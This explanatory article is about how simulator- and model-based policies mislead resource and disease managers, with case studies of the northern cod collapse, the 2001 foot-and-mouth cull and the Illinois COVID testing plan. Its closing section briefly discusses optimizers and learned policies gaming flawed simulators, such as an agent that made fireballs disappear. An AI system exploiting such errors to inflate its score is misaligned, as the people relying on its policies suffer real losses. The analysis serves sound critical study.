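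An operator sometimes doesn't need a trial. If demand has only a few known patterns, the results of the current orders may show which pattern now applies, and the simulator can then work out the best new order. A trial is useful when those results don't show which order is best, or when demand keeps changing and refitting the simulator lags behind.

Parikh and colleagues tested the strategies on 999 simulated vending machines. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than about 3%. When unsold stock was expensive and demand changed across the whole fleet in ways the sales data mostly didn't show, the median gain was 72% with experiments and 51% with refitting alone. When nothing had changed, experiments usually reduced performance by about 2%, but one exploration method reduced it by 16% to 30% and another by 87% to 96%.

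A manager should test actions that the current policy never takes, in situations that occur in practice, where a surprising result would change the policy. The simulator helped Parikh and colleagues estimate the cost and decide whether to test. But when demand changed across the fleet, using the simulator to choose tests worked no better than choosing them at random.

Their proofs assume that units don't affect each other and that one mechanism governs them all. Hundreds of separate lakes might come close, but a single forest or an epidemic would not. The proofs also assume that the simulator was exactly right about the past, which excludes bugs and missing mechanisms, such as the fires that could not spread east. In those cases, learning about untried actions is still difficult, but the calculated cost of a trial is less reliable.

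### When a trial is too slow or cannot be undone

That loss matters most when a failure is permanent. Parikh and colleagues use the simulator to calculate and limit the expected loss from an experiment, and they prove that the real loss can exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors. If the simulator leaves out the collapse of a fish stock, the calculated loss from the trial won't include it.

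A trial without a disaster is weak evidence that a policy is safe. After five uneventful years in one lake, the yearly risk of collapse could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Five uneventful years in each of ten independent lakes would lower that limit to about 6%. Managers would need about 300 uneventful lake-years to rule out a yearly risk above 1%, and more if the lakes share the same weather.

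When outcomes take decades, experts can test the steps in the prediction separately. For example, foresters can check the Deschutes simulator's figure for lodgepole pine without waiting 50 years by measuring the fuel where fires burned 10, 20 and 40 years ago. This works less well if the climate has changed since those fires.

If a failed trial can't be undone, the earlier checks have to be strong enough to justify full adoption, because no later stage can correct the mistake. Besides having a better average score, the policy should stay within the harm limits in every plausible rival model and in the worst held-out years, and its advantage should not depend on conditions that nobody has observed. If it fails any of these checks, managers can test a smaller change, such as a harvest rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4.

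Experts should apply the same checks to the baseline policy, because keeping it can also cause permanent harm. Suppressing every fire lets fuel build up, and a declining fish stock may collapse under the current harvest rule while managers wait for better evidence.

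## Documented cases in which model-based policies misled managers

In 1989, a new assessment showed that Canada's northern cod stock was smaller than managers had believed. They kept the quota high to protect jobs, and three years later they had to close the fishery.

The cod collapse, the British livestock cull of 2001 and the University of Illinois testing plan of 2020 show how an error in a model can shape a decision, and which checks could have revealed the error at the time. None is strictly a case of optimizer exploitation. People set the cod quotas with a simple rule and an estimate of the stock, without a search algorithm, and they compared a few options in the other two cases.

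### Northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992) reports that after European trawlers arrived in large numbers, the yearly catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 by 1978. Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977 and set out to rebuild the stock. The quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and a government task force projected in 1982 that Canada's share alone would reach 400,000 by 1987. From 1984, managers aimed to catch about 16% of the exploitable stock each year, so any error in the stock estimate carried over to the quota.

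Scientists estimated the stock mainly from the ages of the fish that boats had caught. For a generation that has almost died out, they can add up the fish caught over the years, allow for natural deaths and work out how many there were at the start. Most fish of the younger generations are still in the sea, so scientists need another measure of how many remain. The estimate for the current year, on which the quota depends, is therefore the least certain.

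*Advice on the Management of Groundfish Stocks* (1990), by CAFSAC, the committee of scientists that advised the Canadian government, describes two measures of cod abundance. One was a yearly survey by research vessels, which had fished at randomly chosen places in much the same way since 1978. The other was the catch rate of commercial trawlers, in tonnes per hour. For 1988, the estimate of how fast boats were killing cod was about twice as high when based on the survey as when based on catch rates. The stock estimate based on catch rates was correspondingly about twice as large.

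In its 1989 assessment, CAFSAC chose the midpoint between the two results, although the survey data fitted the model much better. It did so because the midpoint agreed with other recent estimates of how heavily boats were fishing the stock, but those estimates were also too low.

Catch rates can mislead because they depend on the crews' skill as well as the number of fish. Canadian trawlers had rarely fished the stock's two northern divisions before about 1978, so their crews were still learning where to find cod. They also acquired better navigation and fish-finding equipment. If the stock falls by 20% while boats become 25% better at finding fish, the catch rate does not change.

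The table shows how the estimates, quotas and catches changed. The quotas and catches come from Emery, who lists the catches from 1989 onwards as provisional.

| Year | Scientific assessment | Quota (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Stock thought to be growing | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| 1989 | Stock is two-thirds of the 1987 estimate; meeting the 16% target would require a quota of 125,000 tonnes | 235,000 | 253,000 |
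| 1990 | Stock was about 800,000 tonnes in 1989, down from its 1984 peak | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | Catches from 100,000 to 215,000 tonnes considered biologically acceptable | 190,000 | 150,000 |
| 1992 | Stock is 520,000 to 640,000 tonnes, possibly the lowest ever observed | 120,000, then closed | – |

CAFSAC corrected part of the error in 1990. It dropped the catch rates from 1978 to 1982, compared both measures with the stock age by age, and used a statistical model that gave more weight to the measure that fitted better. It now estimated the 1989 stock at about 800,000 tonnes, whereas the previous assessment had put the stock at a steady one million. CAFSAC also found that fishing mortality had roughly doubled during the 1980s.

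The 1990 advice was still optimistic. CAFSAC estimated that the generation born in 1986 was about 1.5 times the average size and expected it to increase the spawning stock greatly in 1993, so it saw no need to return to the 16% target immediately. The highest catch it listed for 1991, 215,000 tonnes, would leave the total weight of the stock unchanged if the estimates of growth and young fish were right.

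By 1992, the spawning stock had fallen to between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, from about 400,000 four years earlier. The government closed the fishery on 2 July. About 30,000 people lost their work, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website.

### What caused the collapse, and what could have exposed the error

The overestimate explains the high quotas of the mid-1980s better than the later ones. In January 1989, government scientists said meeting the target would require a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set 235,000, which he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Boats then caught about twice the recommended amount. A perfect model would not have prevented that decision, though earlier warnings might have reduced the cut needed.

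Scientists have also disputed why the cod disappeared. In *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, Myers and Cadigan (1994) examined assessment biologists' view that more cod had died of natural causes. That view came from an analysis that assumed the survey's errors for different ages were independent. This is doubtful, because a survey can miss or overcount fish of every age in the same year. CAFSAC thought this had happened in 1986, when cod were unusually easy for the research trawl to catch. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concluded that increased fishing caused the declines in the cod stocks it studied.

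The role of the catch rates is also disputed. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* points out that people have drawn several lessons from northern cod without checking them against the data, and re-examines the one about catch rates. CAFSAC's account shows that the catch rate data raised its 1989 estimate, but not how much smaller the catches would have been without that data, because officials did not follow the scientific advice that year.

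The scientists had enough data in 1989 to treat the two measures as rival models and test each possible quota in both. Suppose the survey implied a stock of 600,000 tonnes and the catch rates implied 1.2 million. The 16% rule would give a quota of 96,000 tonnes using the survey estimate, 192,000 using the catch rates, and 144,000 using the midpoint of 900,000. If the catch rates are right, the midpoint quota gives up 48,000 tonnes of catch, but most of those fish stay in the sea for later years. If the survey is right, it takes 24% of the stock instead of the intended 16%. A manager who saw both results would have had a reason to choose the lower quota, but averaging the estimates hid the disagreement between them.

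Sensitivity analysis could also have helped. The developers could have assumed that trawlers became 2% better at finding fish each year, as the scientists later did in some of the tests for Atlantic bluefin tuna, and recalculated the quota. At that rate, boats would catch 22% more per hour from the same stock after ten years.

Inshore fishers in small boats had suspected a problem earlier. Their catches fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while scientists believed the stock was growing. Jake Rice, who joined the fisheries department in 1982, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in the 1985 and 1986 assessments, but nobody could explain the conflicting trends. The inshore catch was not a reliable guide either, since it was back to 113,000 tonnes by 1990, two years before the closure. The conflict between inshore and offshore catches was a good reason to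 investigate the stock estimate, but scientists could not determine the number of cod from either catch.

The status of northern cod still depends heavily on modelling choices. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024, after a revised assessment framework lowered the limit below which scientists consider the stock seriously harmed. The quota was 18,000 tonnes that year and 38,000 in 2025. Paul Regular, who leads the assessment, said the number of cod hadn't changed but the interpretation had. The stock is now about twice the new limit, though under the old one it would not have fully recovered. Rice supports the change because the ocean has become less productive for cod. The conservation group Oceana Canada objects to the higher quota and says the stock is weak and likely to decline. A reviewer of a harvest rule should ask for its results under both the old limit and the new one.

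### Later tests of stock assessments

Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, tested whether assessments of other fisheries had similar errors. They collected 986 assessments of 230 stocks. They compared each older assessment's estimate of the spawning stock in its final year with the latest assessment's estimate for the same year, which gave 756 comparisons. They measured each stock as a share of its largest historical size, because managers often use such shares to decide when to cut catches.

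Judged against the latest figures, the older assessments were 11.5% too high on average. They overestimated 152 stocks and underestimated 77. Of the older assessments, 17% were more than 1.5 times the latest figure, and 8.5% were more than double it. Estimates for the same stock and year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average from one assessment to the next. For Pacific cod in the Gulf of Alaska, a typical example, these changes were far larger than the uncertainty ranges in the individual assessments.

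Edgar and colleagues classed a stock as overfished if it was below 40% of its largest size. For these stocks, older assessments often showed a rise in the last two years that later assessments no longer showed. They call this a phantom recovery. It can lead managers to believe that a stock is growing and is larger than it really is.

When estimates of past stock sizes were revised 14 years later, those for collapsed stocks fell by roughly half, while those for healthy stocks rose by about 23%. Edgar and colleagues adjusted current assessments for these errors and calculated that 24 of the 230 stocks had probably fallen below 10% of their largest size, rather than the 13 in the unadjusted assessments. They found no sign that recent assessments were less biased than older ones.

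These results are a strong warning about the final year of an assessment, but the contrast between overfished and healthy stocks may come partly from how Edgar and colleagues sorted them. They used the latest assessment both to classify the stocks and to judge the accuracy of older assessments. Suppose every stock is really at 40% of its largest size, and each assessment has a random error but no bias. Among the stocks that the latest assessment puts at 30%, older assessments will average 40% and seem a third too high. Among those it puts at 50%, older assessments will seem a fifth too low.

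Edgar and colleagues repeated the analysis with stocks classified by their size five years earlier, and the results changed little. This check helps, but estimates five years apart in the same assessment tend to share errors, so classifying the stocks with an independent survey would be a better test. The average overestimate of 11.5% covers all 230 stocks, so it does not depend on how they are classified.

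The comparison also assumes that the latest assessment is the most accurate. This is reasonable on average, since it has the longest record, but the true number of fish remains unknown. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* notes that the historical stock sizes in fisheries databases are themselves the output of models, which may smooth out sudden changes. A simulator that reproduces those figures well may also reproduce the errors of the models behind them.

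Other fishery scientists have reached similar conclusions about how uncertain stock assessments are. *How uncertain are fisheries stock assessments?* (UW School of Aquatic and Fishery Sciences, 2017) describes a study of past Australian assessments that found a 95% chance that an estimate of spawning stock lies between half and double the best estimate. An earlier study of the US west coast had a similar result. In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the paper by Edgar and colleagues, Froese and Pauly (2024) supported that paper's findings. They recommend simpler and more realistic models, and more caution when the results are uncertain, according to GEOMAR, the German research centre where Froese works.

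A reviewer can ask for a version of this test on any simulator that starts from an estimate of the present. The developers remove the last year of data, estimate the state of the system again, and repeat this for perhaps ten earlier years. They then compare each estimate with the full-data estimate for the same year. If the estimates for the final year of each shortened record are usually too high, the policy has probably been starting from too optimistic a state. The developers should also show the assessments managers received in those years, because rerunning today's model on shorter records leaves out any mistakes that were corrected when the model itself changed.

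Developers can then use the same data to test the policy. If past estimates were often 1.5 times too high, they can give the policy estimates with errors of that size and check whether it still avoids a collapse.

### The 2001 foot-and-mouth cull

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs. Inspectors found it at a slaughterhouse in Essex on 20 February 2001, by which time at least 57 British farms were already infected. The government banned the movement of livestock on 23 February and slaughtered the animals on infected farms. Epidemic models then supported a more drastic measure, the contiguous cull, which began on 27 March. It required the slaughter of animals on farms next to infected ones, even if they showed no symptoms. In parts of Cumbria and Scotland, the government also ordered a cull of sheep within 3 kilometres of infected farms.

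*The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) reports that by the end of the epidemic, officials had recorded 2,026 infected premises and pre-emptively culled the animals on 8,570 others. It cites studies suggesting that as few as several per cent of the pre-emptively culled farms were infected.

*Use and abuse of mathematical models* blames "unvalidated predictive models" for the culling policy and says the epidemic and its control killed about ten million animals. In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) mainly object that the movement ban and the slaughter on infected farms had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. They also say that the models relied on data from dissimilar epidemics, inaccurate livestock numbers and improbable assumptions about when infected animals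 release the virus. Blood tests on sheep from the 3-kilometre cull found infection in only one flock.

The daily reports support part of this argument. In *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that reported cases peaked on 21 March, six days before the national cull of neighbouring farms. Farms report symptoms some days after infection, so new infections probably peaked even earlier.

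Shanafelt and colleagues also tested whether the slowdown was visible before the peak. They fitted the early reports with the equation

new cases per day = r × Cᵖ

Here C is the number of cases so far, r sets the speed of growth, and p shows whether growth is slowing. If p is 1, the epidemic grows exponentially. With only 10 to 15 days of data, p could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1. With 20 to 30 days, it was about 0.6 and clearly below 1. When p is 0.6, the growth rate falls by 60% each time the number of cases so far rises tenfold. The contiguous cull began on day 49, so analysts could in principle have seen well before then that an exponential forecast was too pessimistic.

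This is good evidence that the contiguous cull did not start the epidemic's decline, but it does not show that the cull was useless. The disease continued for months after the peak, with an average of three reported cases a day over the last 140 days. A cull that began after the peak could still have shortened this period or prevented new local outbreaks. Shanafelt and colleagues think the movement bans and the culling both probably slowed the epidemic.

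### The defence of the cull

Tildesley and colleagues tried to estimate what would have happened without the contiguous cull. Their model represents every livestock farm in Britain. The rate at which one farm infects another is

rate = susceptibility of the healthy farm × infectiousness of the infected farm × K(distance)

Susceptibility and infectiousness depend on the numbers of cattle and sheep, and K falls as the distance between farms increases. The model can simulate the cull as it happened or with different choices of neighbouring farms. The table shows averages for simulations with the slaughter delays of 2001. The totals include infected farms and those culled as a precaution.

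| Neighbouring farms culled | Farms losing animals | Days until the epidemic ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,145 | 346 |
| Some, chosen at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| Some, lowest risk first | 11,405 | 234 |
| Some, highest risk first | 9,287 | 191 |
| All | 9,223 | 195 |
| None, but all farms within 0.8 km | 11,125 | 137 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |

In the model, even a badly targeted contiguous cull saves about 1,700 farms. It works even if most of the culled farms are uninfected, because removing healthy animals leaves the virus fewer places to spread. Tildesley and colleagues found that officials had mostly culled small sheep farms, although farms with many cattle were more dangerous. They estimate that this mistake led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month.

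The defence uses an adapted version of a model developed during the 2001 epidemic, so it is not an independent test of that model. Its developers estimated the parameters from the 2001 data, when the movement ban, the culls and greater care by farmers were all in effect. The formula above has no term for time, so if farmers became more careful during March, the fitted model could overstate how much culling slowed the spread. Running the model without the cull would then produce too large an epidemic.

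The actual outcome doesn't settle whether the contiguous cull helped either. In 95% of the simulations without that cull, between 9,499 and 16,188 farms lost animals, and the real total of 10,598 is within that range. The real epidemic was slightly shorter than nearly all of those simulated, which is some evidence that the cull helped if the model is otherwise right.

*Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008) had earlier checked the model against individual farms. The model correctly classified 92% of farms as reporting infection, culled for other reasons or left alone. But about 94% of farms were left alone, so predicting no epidemic at all would have scored slightly higher. According to the paper, disease-free regions dominate the 92% figure. The model correctly identified only 5% to 15% of the farms that reported infection.

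The low figure largely reflects the role of chance in which farms catch the disease. Two simulations from the same model agreed with each other about as poorly, so the model predicted individual cases about as well as its own randomness allowed. It did worse at predicting which farms officials would cull. Neither test shows whether the model was right about an epidemic without the contiguous cull, which managers needed to know.

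Some of the data were also uncertain, because officials had declared many farms infected from symptoms alone. Laboratories tested samples from 1,720 of the premises declared infected and confirmed the disease at 77% of them. Some of the unconfirmed farms may have been healthy, in which case the models were fitted to a larger epidemic than the real one.

### What a reviewer could have asked for in March 2001

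The government had only weeks to decide, which was probably too little time for a full comparison of rival models, but some checks would have been quick. The modellers could have fitted their models to the reports up to 20 March, predicted the following week's cases with no contiguous cull, and compared the predictions with the new reports each day. If cases had fallen below the predicted range before the cull began, the forecast that justified it would have been in doubt.

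They could also have varied the assumptions that veterinarians questioned, especially how soon after infection animals release the virus. If animals become infectious well before they show symptoms, vets arrive too late and culling neighbouring farms makes sense. If animals become infectious later, rapid slaughter on the infected farm prevents most of the spread. The choice also depends heavily on transmission rates. When these were low in Tildesley and colleagues' own analysis, culling neighbouring farms only added to the losses. In simulated outbreaks that began in Cumbria, the contiguous cull reduced the average number of farms lost from 9,207 to 6,018, but in Norfolk it raised the number from 28 to 29.

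Blood tests on the first few hundred farms culled would have shown how many were infected. A very low figure would have weakened the claim that the cull was removing hidden infection, leaving only the argument that it helped by thinning out healthy herds.

The measure of success also deserved discussion, because Tildesley and colleagues minimized the number of farms losing animals, so a farm with 20 sheep counted as much as one with 500 cattle. For the national epidemic, culling every farm within 0.8 kilometres of an infected one ended the disease two months sooner than the best contiguous cull, but about 1,900 more farms lost animals. They left the choice between a shorter epidemic and fewer affected farms to policy makers. They had found the 0.8-kilometre radius by running many simulations and keeping the best, so this part of the analysis was a small policy search. For an outbreak starting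 in Cumbria, with faster slaughter, the best radius was 2 kilometres.

Politicians may not have heard how uncertain the models were. For *Wrong, but Useful* (2013), Christley, Mort and colleagues interviewed 24 scientists, policy makers and advisers and compared documents written for different readers. The government's chief scientific adviser told a parliamentary inquiry that modelling had projected "what the outcome would be" under different control measures, but a paper for scientists about the same model said only that it could be used to explore the expected impact. Christley and colleagues argue that a model's authority can come more from its political role than from its quality. A reviewer should therefore read the technical account of a model's uncertainty as well as the summary for decision-makers.

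It is still unclear whether the contiguous cull was a mistake. The critics have the stronger case on what caused the epidemic's peak, but the claim that the cull saved farms afterwards depends on a model that researchers could test only against a comparable epidemic without a cull.

### The University of Illinois testing plan

Some modelling errors show up much faster. In August 2020, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reopened its campus and tested students and staff for COVID-19 twice a week. Its modellers had assumed that students would go to parties, but not that some would keep going after testing positive. Soon after classes began, infections rose well above the forecast.

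A small group can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose an infected student who never isolates infects three others on average, while one who isolates after a positive test infects 0.9. If everyone complies, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If 10% ignore the result, the average becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.11

The outbreak starts to grow when only about 5% of infected students fail to isolate. A modeller who assumed full compliance would have no warning of this, however many times they ran the simulation.

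Sensitivity analysis would have exposed the problem if the range of compliance had included students who ignored a positive test. Staff who supervise student housing could have suggested that range, and told the modellers which students were most likely to break the rules, without knowing anything about epidemic models.

Frequent testing revealed the rise in infections almost immediately, so the university was able to respond within weeks. It restricted undergraduates to essential activities for a fortnight and disciplined students who broke isolation, and infections then fell. The managers of northern cod, by contrast, received one new survey a year and took several years to accept what the surveys implied. The Illinois plan shows that a policy can survive a serious modelling error if managers measure the right outcome often and are willing to change course.

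### When an algorithm does the searching

An algorithm could have made some of these errors worse. When CAFSAC's scientists had two conflicting estimates of the cod stock, they chose the midpoint. An optimizer that could set the weight of each estimate, and was scored on the simulated catch, would have put all the weight on the estimate from catch rates, because it implied twice as many fish. Searching through thousands of options would also have inflated the winning score much more than comparing a few.

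The known examples of learned policies exploiting a simulator come mostly from games and artificial tasks, such as the agent that made fireballs disappear. Two results from resource simulators also looked suspicious. The policy of letting every fire burn scored high, and the neural network fished heavily when the stock was near extinction. Both results had explanations other than exploitation of the simulator, and neither policy left the research stage.

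Learned policies for forests, fisheries and epidemics are still mostly confined to research, so the short list of documented failures is not evidence that they are safe. For the same reason, it is impossible to say how often policies exploiting simulator errors would cause real damage, or which checks would catch the problem most reliably.

The documented cases are also an uneven sample. A fishery's collapse leads to inquiries and decades of research, but slow declines may go unnoticed, particularly when managers judge a policy with the same model that produced it.

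After decades of research on the cod and foot-and-mouth cases, experts still disagree about how much the models were to blame. Investigators of a failed learned policy would face the same questions about weather, politics and human behaviour, and new ones about the optimizer. Developers can make the cause easier to trace by saving the exact policy, the simulator version, the scores of rejected candidates and the predictions made before the policy was used. Investigators could then rerun the policy in the simulator under the conditions that actually occurred. If the simulator still predicted success, they would know it was missing something important.
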